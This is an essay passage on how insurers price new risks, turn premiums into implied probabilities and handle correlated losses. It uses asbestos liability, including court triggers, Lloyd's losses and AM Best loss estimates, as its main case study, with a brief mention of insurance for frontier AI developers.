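# How insurers have mispriced new long-tail and correlated risks, and what this implies for frontier AI

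## How insurers price a new risk, and how a premium can be read as a probability

An insurer accepts a fixed payment, the premium, and promises in return to pay for certain losses if they occur. The limit is the most the insurer will pay under the policy, either for one event or for a whole policy period. For familiar risks such as house fires and car accidents, insurers work out the premium from long records of past claims. A new risk has no such record, and several times insurers have covered one for little or no charge and then paid heavily. They did this with asbestos disease under liability policies, computer attacks under property policies, and pandemic closures under business interruption cover, which replaces income that a business loses while it cannot operate. They have priced other new risks reasonably well, or charged too much for them.

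Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, now raises the same problem. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that high-limit cover for the leading developers might cost 6 to 10% of the limit, based on conversations with insurers. Part of that price may reflect the market's estimate of the danger, but how much depends on how insurers set prices.

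### The parts of a premium

A manufacturer of soup or shoes knows what the product cost before selling it. An insurer finds out afterwards. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices), therefore build the premium out of estimates:

premium = expected losses + cost of handling claims + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

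The cost of handling claims includes legal fees for defending against them. Underwriting expenses are brokers' commissions, advertising, premium taxes and the cost of running the head office. The profit compensates shareholders for providing the capital that the insurer must hold in case claims exceed premiums.

The expected loss per policy is the frequency of claims (the number per policy) multiplied by their severity (the average cost of a claim). In an example from Werner and Modlin, 7,500 claims cost $18.75 million, so the severity is $2,500. Suppose 150,000 policies produced those claims. The frequency is then 5%, the expected loss per policy is $125, and an insurer that needs 40% of its premium for expenses and profit must charge about $208.

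The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) sets out what a US insurance rate should include. The society withdrew it in 2020 and restored it in 2021 as a reference for rates under US regulation. Its first principle is that a rate is "an estimate of the expected value of future costs". Actuaries use past claims only as evidence about future ones, and adjust them for inflation, new legislation and changes in how courts behave. They add an allowance for catastrophes, which a short record may not contain. The rate should also include a charge for random variation from year to year and a contingency provision for any systematic gap between the estimated and true expected costs.

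All of this requires some past claims to start from. Where a risk's own history is too thin, the Casualty Actuarial Society directs actuaries to the history of similar risks, and it accepts informed judgment so long as the actuary documents it. That leaves insurers a great deal of discretion, and they used it in different ways in the early years of cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer attacks and data breaches. *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a study of the pricing documents that insurers file with US regulators, which found that many charged a flat rate while others adjusted for the buyer's revenue, industry and security measures. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) collected filings from 26 insurers in California and found base premiums for cyber liability cover ranging from $1,196 to $21,084. Differences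 in what the policies covered explain part of that eighteenfold range, but its size also suggests that the insurers held very different views of the risk, or had little basis for any view.

Buyers then choose among these prices. Woods writes in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that for the first two decades of the cyber market, applicants and brokers sought out the insurers with the lowest prices and the loosest standards. The premiums people paid therefore came disproportionately from the most optimistic insurers. Woods and colleagues note that some insurers may also underprice a new line on purpose, because selling policies is a way to acquire claims data or because the new risk diversifies a portfolio heavy in natural disasters. Caution, by contrast, raises premiums, because an insurer that does not know a probability often adds an extra charge, called an ambiguity loading, with no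 rise in expected claims. An outsider who sees only the final price cannot tell which effect was stronger.

### From a premium to a yearly probability

With those reservations, the arithmetic can run backwards. The loss ratio is claims divided by the premiums earned over the same period. If an observer knows, or can guess, the loss ratio that the insurer was aiming for, then the premium gives an implied probability, the yearly chance of a loss that would justify the price:

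implied yearly probability = premium × expected loss ratio ÷ expected payment

A policy with a $1 million limit that costs $10,000 a year has a rate on line, the premium divided by the limit, of 1%. If the insurer expects a loss ratio of 60%, it expects to pay $6,000 of that premium in claims. If any loss would be total, the premium implies an annual probability of loss of 0.6% ($6,000 divided by $1 million), or about one loss every 167 years.

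The result is only as accurate as the observer's assumptions about the loss ratio and the size of the payment. Trout puts the usual target loss ratio between 40 and 60%; at 40%, the same policy implies a yearly probability of 0.4%. The assumption about payment matters more. If a typical loss would cost the insurer $250,000, the same $6,000 implies a yearly probability of 2.4%. A premium fixes only the product of probability and payment, so many combinations of the two are consistent with it. The loss ratio in the formula must also be the one the insurer expected when it set the price, because the ratio that later emerged reflects what happened in those years.

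Woods and colleagues applied this inversion to 6,828 prices. They assumed that each premium equals the expected payment times a loading factor, which is 1 divided by the expected loss ratio (a 60% loss ratio gives about 1.67). An insurer pays the part of a loss above the deductible, up to the limit, so comparing its prices for different deductibles and limits shows how likely it thinks losses of each size are. The researchers searched for the loss distributions that came closest to reproducing the prices. For a retailer with $50 million in revenue, they inferred a 2.3% yearly chance of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. They set the loading factor at 1, which counts the insurer's expenses and profit as claims and so overstates the risk. On the $10,000 policy above, a loading factor of 1 would give a probability of 1% instead of 0.6%.

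Once a loss passes the policy's limit, the insurer pays the same amount however large the loss grows. A $1 million policy should therefore cost the same for a factory that could do $2 million of damage to its neighbours as for one that could do $2 billion, if the two accidents are equally likely. Premiums reflect losses up to the limit, but any statistical method can infer very little from them about losses beyond it.

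### What has to happen before an insurer pays

The formula yields the probability of an insurance payment, which can be a good deal smaller than the probability of harm. Someone must suffer a loss. For liability insurance, a court must then hold the policyholder legally responsible, or the policyholder must settle for fear that one will. For business interruption cover the corresponding step may be a government order to close. The wording of the policy must reach the event, and the loss must have an amount. Written out:

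expected insured loss = chance of harm × chance of legal responsibility (or closure), given harm × chance that the wording covers it, given both × average payment

Suppose the chance of harm is 2% a year, courts would hold the policyholder responsible half the time, the policy wording would cover 60% of those cases, and the insurer would pay the full $1 million each time. Expected claims would be $6,000 a year, which matches the claims portion of the $10,000 premium. An implied probability of 0.6% is therefore consistent with a 2% chance of harm, and reading it as the chance of harm would understate the risk by a factor of more than three.

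If the hazard stays the same but courts begin to hold every such policyholder responsible, and to read every such policy as covering the harm, the expected loss rises from $6,000 to $20,000, twice the premium the insurer has already collected. This can happen even if everyone judged the physical danger correctly. For each of asbestos, computer attacks and pandemic closures, we have to establish which of these terms the insurers got wrong.

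Correlation between policies does not change the expected loss, but it does change how far the actual loss can differ from it. An insurer with 1,000 of the $10,000 policies collects $10 million a year and expects six total losses, or $6 million. If the losses are independent, claims exceed premiums in only about 4% of years. If instead a single cause would strike all 1,000 policyholders at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99.4% of years and $1 billion in the other 0.6%, which still averages $6 million a year. Insurers call such a build-up of policies with a common cause of loss an accumulation.

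Even slight correlation does a lot of damage. For *n* policies, each with a chance *p* of a total loss and a correlation *ρ* between any two, the standard deviation of the number of losses (a measure of its typical distance from the average) is

√[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)]

If losses are independent, the 1,000 policies have a standard deviation of about 2.4 losses around the expected six. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 8.1. Insurance works because, when losses are independent, an insurer's results become steadier relative to its size as it sells more policies. At a correlation of 0.01, growth doesn't help much, because the standard deviation in this example never falls below about 1.3 times the expected loss, however many policies the insurer sells. An insurer that overlooks the correlation may price the expected loss correctly and still hold far too little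 capital, or charge far too little for the use of that capital.

### When a price counts as wrong

An insurer has mispriced a risk if the premium's allowance for claims is far from what claims would cost on average over many repetitions of the same year. A large loss does not by itself show this, since insurers are in the business of paying for large losses. Because a year cannot be repeated, the price has to be tested indirectly, by working out how often the probability implied by the premium would produce the losses that occurred. If the answer is almost never, the price was wrong, but if it is fairly often, the losses are compatible with the price and are little evidence either way. A price can be wrong in this sense even if it was reasonable given what was known at the time.

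The test is weak for rare events, and weaker than people tend to think. A loss with a 1% yearly chance has a 90.4% chance (0.99^10) of not occurring in ten years, so an insurer that charged nothing for the risk would look prudent after about nine decades out of ten. It takes 69 years before the loss is more likely than not to have occurred, and about 300 loss-free years before a statistician could reject the 1% figure at the conventional 5% level. Selling more policies does not speed this up if one event would hit all of them, because a thousand such policies still provide only one observation a year.

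Bad years are also hard to interpret. An event with a 1% chance each year happens in about one decade in ten, so if it happens in the third year of a new line, that does not refute the 1% estimate. It is strong evidence against a premium that implied a chance of one in 10,000, because such an event would happen in only about one decade in a thousand.

The same caution applies to loss ratios. Trout treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or of unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% as a sign of overpricing. These bands suit a line with many small claims, but they can mislead when large losses are rare. Suppose ordinary claims take 30% of premiums every year, and a catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance would cost thirty years' premiums. The catastrophe adds another 30% on average, so the true expected loss ratio is 60%, which is on target. But in nine decades out of ten the insurer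 will report a steady 30%, and competitors will conclude that they can cut prices.

Silent cover is cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes, and for which the insurer calculated no charge. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Warren Buffett told shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, his insurance and investment group, that the whole industry had included terrorism in policies covering other risks and had "received no additional premium" (Insurance Journal, 2001). Dividing the premium on such a property policy by its limit gives a rough probability of fire and storm, but not of terrorism. Only affirmative cover, which names a risk and charges for it, gives an implied probability of that risk. The insurer may misprice the cover badly, but the implied probability can still be compared with events.

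Insurers can also make mistakes after claims begin, by setting their reserves too low. A reserve is money set aside for claims the insurer still expects to pay, both those already reported and those nobody has reported yet. The reserves plus the payments already made give the ultimate loss, the estimated total the insurer will pay for one source of claims. Werner and Modlin warn that the known claims may take many years to reach that total. Setting too small a reserve is a separate mistake from charging too low a premium, and successive estimates of the ultimate loss for the same policies will reveal it. The two mistakes are linked, however, because actuaries price next year's policies from the estimated cost of earlier ones. An insurer that underestimates its old claims will therefore tend to undercharge for new cover.

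### Long-tail and short-tail business

The more slowly claims arrive, the longer an insurer can remain in error. In its annual filing, Berkshire Hathaway uses "claim-tail" for the time between when a claim occurs and when it is settled or paid. Crop and hail insurance have short tails, since the farmer sees the damage and the insurer pays within about a season. In Berkshire Hathaway's shareholder letter (2025), Buffett contrasted them with medical malpractice and product liability, where an insurer may report "large but fictitious profits" for years or even decades. Berkshire was still making substantial payments on asbestos exposures from fifty or more years earlier.

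Lawyers use a narrower definition. The law article *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* defines a long-tail claim as one in which wrongful conduct causes a hidden injury that appears only many years later. The standard examples are asbestos and hazardous waste that seeps slowly into groundwater, and they are the only cases below that are long-tail by this definition. The NotPetya attack, the losses under cyber policies, the pandemic closures and the terrorist attacks of 2001 all involved damage that the victims noticed promptly, even where disputes over policy wording lasted years. A nuclear accident is also sudden, although illness from the radiation may take much longer to appear. These cases resemble asbestos because the risks were new and one cause could produce losses on many policies at once.

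The difference in timing changes what an insurer can do about a mistake. Buffett wrote in the same letter that selling ten-year policies against hurricanes and wildfires would be madness, but that a one-year commitment is generally manageable because Berkshire Hathaway can change the contract when it changes its mind. This protects insurers in short-tail business because, although the first disaster is expensive, within a year or so they have raised the price or excluded the risk.

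Liability insurance gives no such protection if the insurer sells occurrence policies, which pay for injury during the policy period whenever the claim is made. An insurer that sells a one-year occurrence policy may have to pay claims decades later, under whatever law the courts have developed by the time the victims sue. If it discovers a slow-acting hazard, it can stop selling cover for it but can still owe money for every year in which it sold that cover. A claims-made policy pays only for claims made during its period, so the actuary who sets the price doesn't have to forecast as far ahead, which Werner and Modlin give as its advantage.

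## Asbestos claims under general liability policies

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral that builders and manufacturers used in insulation, plaster and roofing for much of the twentieth century. Its fibres scar the lungs and cause cancer. Companies that made asbestos products held general liability policies, and in the 1970s they began asking their insurers to cover claims from people who had fallen ill after first breathing the dust decades earlier.

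*Asbestos Litigation*, a 1982 note in the *Indiana Law Review*, describes the three most common asbestos diseases. Asbestosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, generally takes at least ten years to produce symptoms. Lung cancer takes at least fifteen. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, may take 30 to 35 years to appear and then kills within about two, and very light exposure can cause it. Doctors cannot say on what date any of these diseases began, but a liability policy pays only for injury during its own period, so a great deal of money came to depend on that date.

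### What doctors and life insurers knew

An asbestos worker treated by a British doctor, Montague Murray, died in 1900, and a post-mortem found extensive lung disease not caused by tuberculosis. Murray described the case to a government committee in 1906. British Home Office factory inspectors knew of only one other such death before 1928, when another case persuaded them to open an inquiry.

By 1918, life insurers in the United States and Canada already generally declined asbestos workers, according to Frederick Hoffman's *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades*, a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hoffman wrote that they did so "on account of the assumed health-injurious conditions of the industry". They appear to have acted on little evidence. Hoffman was the statistician of Prudential, a large life insurer, whose records for 1907 to 1914 contained just 13 deaths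 of asbestos workers, three of them from tuberculosis. He called these data insufficient for definite conclusions.

The best figures Hoffman could find were British. Edgar Collis, a factory inspector, had reported five deaths from phthisis (then the usual name for tuberculosis of the lungs) in five years at a factory where fewer than 40 people worked with asbestos. That is at least 25 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, compared with the 1.6 per 1,000 Hoffman gives for all men in England and Wales. However, Collis was following up information from the registrar-general, so this factory may have been unusually bad.

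Hoffman thought the dust was self-evidently harmful, but he expected it to harm people by making them vulnerable to tuberculosis. He did not describe asbestosis as a separate disease or link asbestos to cancer. Life insurers did not single out asbestos either. Hoffman writes that they all considered flint workers uninsurable too, which suggests that they were suspicious of dusty trades in general.

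Knowledge of the danger spread slowly from there, and accounts differ on when it became general. In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a case about one manufacturer's insurance, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit wrote that experts recognised the link between prolonged exposure and asbestosis by the 1930s, but that the general danger was not fully recognised until the late 1960s or early 1970s. These statements can both be true, because the early cases came from textile factories, where workers handled raw fibre all day, and the effects on people who used the finished products took longer to establish. Selikoff (1964) studied one such group, the 1,522 members of two insulation workers' union branches in the New York area. Life insurers had meanwhile kept an interest in the subject. The Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957), a body for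 the staff who decide which applicants life insurers accept, heard a presentation on asbestos workers' health at its April meeting that year.

### The policies and their price

Liability insurers continued to cover asbestos manufacturers under the comprehensive general liability policy, a standard contract that protects a business against most claims by outsiders for injury or damage. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1986), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, illustrates the policy's breadth with a customer who slips on a wet floor and a kitchen stove that explodes because of a manufacturing defect. The cover that applied to the stove also applied to disease caused by a product.

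This breadth of coverage makes it hard to say what insurers charged for asbestos. Industry representatives told GAO that insurers had greatly underestimated future payments when setting past premiums, because they had not expected to cover claims so long after a policy ended. The industry was defending steep price increases at the time, so it had an interest in saying this, but later claims support the statement. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Keene, which made insulation products, lists the company's insurers from 1961 to 1980 and quotes the policy wording at length, but does not give the premiums. Even a full set of premiums would not show the charge for asbestos, because each was a single price for slips, explosions and everything else the policy covered. Separating out the part meant for asbestos disease would require the underwriters' calculations, if they made any.

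Asbestos was close to a pure case of silent cover, and the manufacturers who bought the policies seem to have thought about the disease as little as their insurers did. *Compensation for Occupational Disease*, an article in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*, argues that asbestos manufacturers bought too little insurance because they did not anticipate their future liability. If they had foreseen the lawsuits and hidden them from their insurers, we would expect them to have bought much more.

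### From "accident" to "occurrence"

Insurers introduced the general liability policy across the United States in 1941. Aylward explains in *The Short, Happy Life of the 1973 CGL Form* that until 1966 the standard wording covered losses "caused by accident", and that many courts took this to mean sudden events. Under that reading, a boiler explosion was an accident, but twenty years of breathing asbestos dust might not be.

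In 1966 two industry bodies, the National Bureau of Casualty Underwriters and the American Mutual Insurance Alliance, replaced "accident" with "occurrence" in the standard general liability policy. They defined an occurrence to include "injurious exposure to conditions" that results in injury during the policy period, if the policyholder neither expected nor intended the injury. The drafters clearly meant to cover gradual harm. Some insurers had already moved in that direction. For example, the policy that the Insurance Company of North America (INA) sold to Keene from January 1965 referred to "occurrences or accidents".

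It is less clear how much gradual harm the drafters expected to pay for. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that most of Keene's policies treated continuous exposure within one policy period as a single occurrence, which restricted the insurer to a single limit. None of the policies addressed exposure that ran through several policy periods. The drafters seem to have had in mind a leak or a fume that might injure people over some months, and not to have considered a process lasting thirty years. Two decades later, the industry told GAO that it had never intended to cover claims "forever after" a policy's expiry. That is consistent with the gap in the wording, although by then insurers had a strong interest in saying so.

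The new definition tied cover to the date of the injury and set no deadline for claims, so old policies stayed open to later ones. This was harmless for ordinary accidents. Hogg (1998), in *The Tale of a Tail*, compares this cover with car insurance, where nobody disputes that the policy in force on the day of a crash also pays for complications the victim develops later. The date of a crash is known, and most claims follow soon after. Asbestos injuries came from no single accident and had no date that anyone could observe.

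Aylward notes that a 1973 revision dropped the words "during the policy period" from the contract's central promise to pay, and that the omission contributed to years of dispute over which policies applied. The words remained in the definition of bodily injury.

### Borel and the growth of claims

Workers with asbestosis had long been able to claim workers' compensation, which provides fixed benefits and normally replaces the right to sue the employer. Manufacturers of the products they handled had no such protection, but to win a lawsuit, workers had to prove that the manufacturers were legally to blame.

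Clarence Borel had installed industrial insulation for 33 years and contracted both asbestosis and mesothelioma. He sued the manufacturers whose products he had used. Judge Wisdom (1973) described the case as being about a manufacturer's duty to warn insulation workers of danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the Fifth Circuit held the manufacturers strictly liable, so Borel had to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous but not that they had been careless. The court found that the manufacturers had failed to test their products and had ignored scientific knowledge of the danger that had been public for more than thirty years.

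The court also made each manufacturer liable for all of Borel's damages, however small its share of the exposure. Under this rule, called joint and several liability, what a company might owe depended less on what it had sold. If a worker had used Keene's insulation for one year and other companies' insulation for several more, he could recover everything from Keene. Keene's insurers would then owe the same amount, because they had agreed to pay "all sums" that Keene became legally obliged to pay. The D.C. Circuit wrote that "the terms of the policies incorporate evolving tort doctrines", which meant that a liability insurer's obligations could grow as courts changed the law of compensation for injury.

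Other workers sued after Borel. By the summer of 1979 one manufacturer, Forty-Eight Insulations, faced more than 1,300 suits, and by 1981 Eagle-Picher faced over 5,000 and Keene over 6,000. *Asbestos Litigation* counted about 20,000 suits pending in 1982. It also reported that 8 to 11 million American workers had been exposed to asbestos since the start of the Second World War, and that experts expected at least 200,000 deaths by 2000.

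### Which year's policy must pay

The manufacturers passed the suits to their insurers. Most manufacturers had changed insurers several times, so the courts had to choose a trigger, the event that decides which year's policy must pay. The parties proposed three main triggers.

The manifestation trigger dates the injury to when the disease becomes apparent. Its supporters argued that ordinary people do not call a few altered cells an injury, and that many exposed workers never fall ill. A federal court in Massachusetts accepted this view in 1981 in a case between Eagle-Picher and its insurers. Eagle-Picher was the only manufacturer to argue for this trigger. It had used asbestos from 1931 to 1971 but was uninsured before 1968, so a trigger based on exposure would have left it paying for most of those years itself.

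The exposure trigger treats injury as occurring when the worker inhales asbestos fibres, because medical evidence showed that the fibres begin to damage lung tissue soon after lodging in it. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, adopted this rule in a 1980 case involving the manufacturer Forty-Eight Insulations. The court divided the cost of defending the suits in proportion to time, and required the manufacturer to pay a share for the years when it had no insurance.

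Under the continuous trigger, which the D.C. Circuit adopted in Keene, every policy in force at any time between the first inhalation of asbestos and the appearance of the disease must cover the claim.

Keene's insurance history shows how much was at stake. INA insured Keene from the end of 1961 to August 1968, Aetna until August 1971, Hartford until October 1974 and Liberty Mutual until October 1980. (Liberty also sold Keene a policy in 1967, but its application to asbestos was in dispute, and the example below leaves it out.) The example is a worker who breathed dust from Keene's products from 1962 to 1971 and whose asbestosis appeared in early 1978.

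| Trigger | What counts as injury | Who pays Keene's liability to this worker |
|---|---|---|
| Manifestation | The appearance of the disease in 1978 | Liberty alone |
| Exposure, divided by time | Inhaling fibres, 1962 to 1971 | INA about 66%, Aetna 30%, Hartford 4% |
| Continuous (the rule in Keene) | Any part of the process, 1962 to 1978 | Whichever insurer Keene chooses, in full up to the policy's limit; the insurers then divide the cost among themselves |

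Hartford argued for the rule that gives it 4%. INA and Aetna, whose policies had ended years before most of the diseases appeared, argued for manifestation. Liberty did too, which makes sense given that the policies it sold Keene from 1976 had large deductibles. Judge Patricia Wald, who agreed with most of the ruling, remarked that the parties' positions often depended on "their economic interests in a particular case".

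The court chose the continuous trigger based on what Keene could reasonably have expected its policies to cover. If exposure alone triggered cover, a company would have had none for disease that appeared while it was insured but came from dust inhaled before it bought its first policy. If manifestation alone did, insurers could have collected premiums throughout the years of exposure and then withdrawn just before the claims arrived. By 1976 the danger was widely known and insurers had stopped selling adequate cover, but thousands of people who had inhaled the fibres years earlier had not yet fallen ill. The court concluded that only a trigger covering exposure, manifestation and the years between them would give Keene the certainty it had paid for. It also relied on the rule that courts read ambiguous insurance wording in favour of the policyholder, and blamed the insurers for failing to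 write policies that dealt with slow-developing disease.

Judge Wald objected that, under the majority's rule, a manufacturer that had bought a single policy at some point during a worker's illness could pass the whole claim to its insurer, up to the limit, and pay nothing for the years when it had chosen to go without insurance. She thought it fairer to make the manufacturer pay for those years, as the Sixth Circuit had. The majority replied that the insurers had promised to pay "all sums" and that nothing in the policies reduced the payment when part of the injury fell outside the policy period. The majority has the better argument on the wording, but Wald has a point about pricing, because an insurer that charges for one year's risk and pays for twenty years' injury has not collected a premium for most of what it covers.

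### Twenty policies and one cause

The continuous trigger also changed the total cover available. Suppose a manufacturer bought a policy every year from 1961 to 1980, each with a limit of $1 million for all claims in that year. A hundred workers inhaled its asbestos dust from 1961 to 1970, all fell ill in 1980, and the manufacturer owes each one $200,000, or $20 million in total.

Under the manifestation trigger, only the 1980 policy applies. It pays $1 million, and the manufacturer pays the other $19 million. Under the exposure trigger, the ten policies from 1961 to 1970 apply and pay $10 million. Under the continuous trigger, all twenty policies cover every worker, so the manufacturer can assign five workers to each policy and collect the full $20 million.

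The D.C. Circuit did not allow Keene to add together the limits of several policies for a single injury. If one worker in the example won $3 million, the manufacturer could choose any of the twenty policies but would collect only $1 million. This restriction gave insurers little protection when there were thousands of claimants, since the manufacturer could assign each new claim to a policy that had not reached its limit.

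Courts disagreed about whether policyholders could add together, or "stack," the limits of policies from several years. IRMI's *Stacking Insurance Limits* describes two conflicting California Court of Appeal decisions from the 1990s. In one, the insurer had to add together its limits for three years, and in the other, the policyholder could recover no more than one year's limit. The Third Circuit later refused to let the manufacturer Treesdale stack its policies, because the court treated all the asbestos claims as one occurrence and the policies contained a clause against accumulating limits. Insurers could evidently limit this exposure through policy wording if they anticipated the problem when they wrote the policies.

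If one insurer had sold all twenty policies in the example at a rate on line of 1%, it would have collected $200,000 over two decades, before investment income. It would probably have assumed that it could lose at most $1 million in a year and that good years would offset bad ones. But its exposure accumulated from year to year, and a single cause used up all twenty limits at once. An underwriter reviewing the account in any one year would have had no reason to notice the accumulation.

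### The cost and who bore it

About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States by the end of 2002, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a study by the RAND research institute. The claimants had named at least 8,400 companies and other organisations as defendants. Businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion on these claims, or about $96,000 per claimant.

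Claimants kept about 42 cents of each dollar spent on asbestos litigation (about $29 billion in total). Their lawyers' fees and related costs took 27 cents (about $19 billion), and the defendants' legal costs took 31 cents (about $22 billion).

RAND's summary does not separate insurers' payments from defendants' own, but the policies show which costs insurers had to cover in principle. Insurers owed compensation, including the share that went to claimants' lawyers, up to the limit of each policy that a court ruled had been triggered. They also had to defend the policyholder against every covered suit, "even if any of the allegations of the suit are groundless". Hogg notes that one aim of later policy changes was to count defence costs towards the limit, which implies that insurers had often paid them on top of the limit under older policies. An underwriter who took $1 million as the most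 a policy could cost had therefore left out defence costs, which became almost a third of the total bill. Manufacturers were liable for whatever exceeded the limits, and at least 73 companies facing large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004.

Even a well-informed underwriter in the 1970s might not have foreseen where the later growth in claims came from. People with non-cancerous conditions filed about 90% of new claims, and Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that most of them could still carry on their daily activities. Claims also spread well beyond companies that mined asbestos or made products from it. By 2002, at least one company had been sued in 75 of the 83 industries in the US government's classification, including textiles, paper, glass and food, where asbestos had been present in the workplace but not in the product. An insurer that had refused to cover any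 asbestos manufacturer could therefore still have faced asbestos claims.

### Lloyd's of London and Equitas

The losses reached London through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and through policies that London underwriters sold directly to American companies. Much of this business went to Lloyd's, a market in which groups called syndicates accept risks. At the time, wealthy individuals known as "names" provided the syndicates' capital and had unlimited personal liability for their share of the losses.

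Lloyd's was badly suited to this kind of hazard. A syndicate traded for a single year and normally closed its accounts after three, by paying a later syndicate to take over any outstanding claims. To set that payment, it had to estimate what the old policies would eventually cost. According to Hogg, insurers with American liability policies could no longer "close the books" on a year, because claims against it kept arriving and in some cases were still increasing. If a syndicate paid too little to close a year, the loss passed to names who had joined long after the original underwriters had collected the premiums.

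As losses mounted, several syndicates called on their names for money, and some names went bankrupt. Others sued in England and the United States. Lloyd's was also paying for pollution claims, Hurricane Hugo and the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, so liability insurance did not cause the whole crisis. In 1996 Lloyd's transferred its non-life policies from 1992 and earlier to a new company, Equitas, which took a payment from the names and handled the remaining claims. This separated the old losses from the market's new business, but the old losses remained hard to estimate, and estimates of the total cost of asbestos kept rising.

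### The policy changes of 1986

US insurers responded through the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the industry's standard policies and at the time had more than 1,300 affiliated insurers. ISO began work on a revision in the mid-1970s and introduced it in 1986, during a general shortage of liability insurance. GAO identified three major changes through interviews with 12 organisations representing insurers and buyers.

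ISO offered a claims-made version of the general liability policy alongside a revised occurrence version. The claims-made policy didn't cover claims made after the policy year, so the insurer would know roughly what it owed once the year ended. The policy could also exclude injuries from before a "retroactive date", and insurers could add a "laser" endorsement to exclude a specific past event that they expected to cause claims.

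The revision also placed an overall limit on every type of cover. For injuries arising from a company's premises and operations, the old policy had limited only the payout per occurrence, and insurers feared that courts might count one event as many occurrences. GAO gives the example of a town whose water supply has been poisoned. If a court treated the poisoning as one occurrence, the insurer would owe the limit once, but if it counted each drink of water separately, the insurer might owe the limit thousands of times.

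The third change, in 1986, broadened the pollution exclusion. The 1973 policy excluded pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". ISO removed that exception, and the result became known as the absolute pollution exclusion, though GAO describes the change more cautiously as removing part of the pollution cover.

By September 1986, 39 states had approved both the occurrence and claims-made versions of the policy. Five had accepted only the occurrence version, five had not acted, and Hawaii had rejected both. The occurrence policy survived, with firmer limits and exclusions, though Hogg writes as if the claims-made policy replaced it. Aylward, writing much later, calls the attempt to abandon occurrence cover "abortive" and notes that 19 states sued the insurers and ISO under antitrust law.

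ISO told regulators that the change would not affect policies already sold. Some insurers nevertheless began to argue that a loss should be spread over the years between the injury and the claim, and that an old policy should pay only for the years it covered. In Hogg's example, a company with a $1 million policy suffers a chemical spill in 1985 and can buy no further cover for it. If the claim arrives at once, the insurer owes $1 million. If it arrives in 1992, the insurer divides the loss over eight years and offers $125,000. Hogg argues that no reasonable buyer of the original policy could have foreseen this reading. He is probably right, although insurers could also argue that they could not have foreseen the continuous trigger when they sold the policies.

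### Whether the insurers could have known

Hoffman's report appears to show that liability insurers had reason to know asbestos was dangerous. If life insurers were turning asbestos workers away by 1918, people in the insurance business already knew of the danger. The D.C. Circuit and the Fifth Circuit also both found that doctors had known about asbestosis for decades by the time the claims arrived.

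Life insurers faced a much simpler decision than liability insurers. A life policy pays when the person dies, whatever the cause and whoever is to blame, so life insurers could act on a suspicion that asbestos workers died young. Refusing a worker cost them one small premium. A liability insurer had to judge whether workers would fall ill, sue the manufacturer, and win. If it refused a manufacturer because of 13 deaths in Prudential's files, it lost the whole account to a competitor.

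The answers to the last two questions changed far more than the medical evidence did. Suppose an underwriter in 1950 had forecast the number of future asbestos victims perfectly but assumed that one in a thousand would ever recover damages from a manufacturer. If half of them eventually did, claims would be 500 times the forecast. Also underestimating the number of victims by half would only have doubled that error. In *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution*, Kenneth Abraham considers the rise of liability for slow-acting harm comparable in importance to the nineteenth century's adoption of liability for negligence. He stresses that judges brought about almost all of this change case by case, over decades. It is doubtful that anyone could have predicted it, since federal courts read nearly identical policy wording in three different ways between 1980 and 1982.

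The defence that insurers could not have foreseen asbestos claims is much stronger for the policies of the 1940s and 1950s than for those sold after 1966. By then Selikoff had published his study of insulation workers, and the insurance industry was rewriting its standard policy to include injury from prolonged exposure. Even without foreseeing the 1973 Borel decision, insurers could have seen that the new wording might cover disease as well as accidents. They could have excluded asbestos, or limited what they would pay when one exposure spanned several policies. Liberty began imposing large deductibles on Keene's asbestos claims in 1976, about four years after Keene had stopped making asbestos products.

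## Revised estimates of asbestos and pollution losses

By the 1980s insurers knew about the asbestos claims, but they still had to estimate what their old policies would cost. Those estimates are evidence of how well the industry reserved for losses, but not of how well it had set premiums decades earlier.

US insurers underestimated their asbestos losses for a long time. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By the end of 2000, insurers had paid $22.2 billion for asbestos and held another $10.5 billion in reserves, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Current Issues in Asbestos Litigation* (2006). The total of $32.7 billion is about a third of the current estimate of the ultimate loss.

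### AM Best's estimates

AM Best, a US credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, has published estimates of the ultimate loss since at least 1994. The estimates cover US property and liability insurers, and the figures from 2001 are net of what those insurers recover from reinsurers.

| Date of estimate | Asbestos | Pollution |
|---|---|---|
| March 1994 | about $40 billion | $255 billion |
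| January 1996 | $40 billion (the same in 1997) | $66 billion |
| May 2001 | $65 billion | $56 billion |
| December 2009 | $75 billion | $42 billion |
| December 2012 | $85 billion | $42 billion |
| November 2016 | $100 billion | $42 billion |
| November 2018 | $100 billion | $46 billion |
| December 2025 | $100 billion | $46 billion |

Every revision has raised the asbestos estimate. Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses* reports that the agency raised it in 2001 because more defendants were going bankrupt, lawyers were suing companies with weaker links to asbestos, serious illnesses were peaking, and manufacturers were reopening policies that had already paid out. *Asbestos* (2002), by actuaries at the consulting firm Milliman, explains how manufacturers reopened their policies. Some had also installed asbestos, and once they had used up their cover for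 product claims, they argued that workers had inhaled the dust during installation. That moved the claims to the cover for a company's operations, which generally had no overall limit in the old policies.

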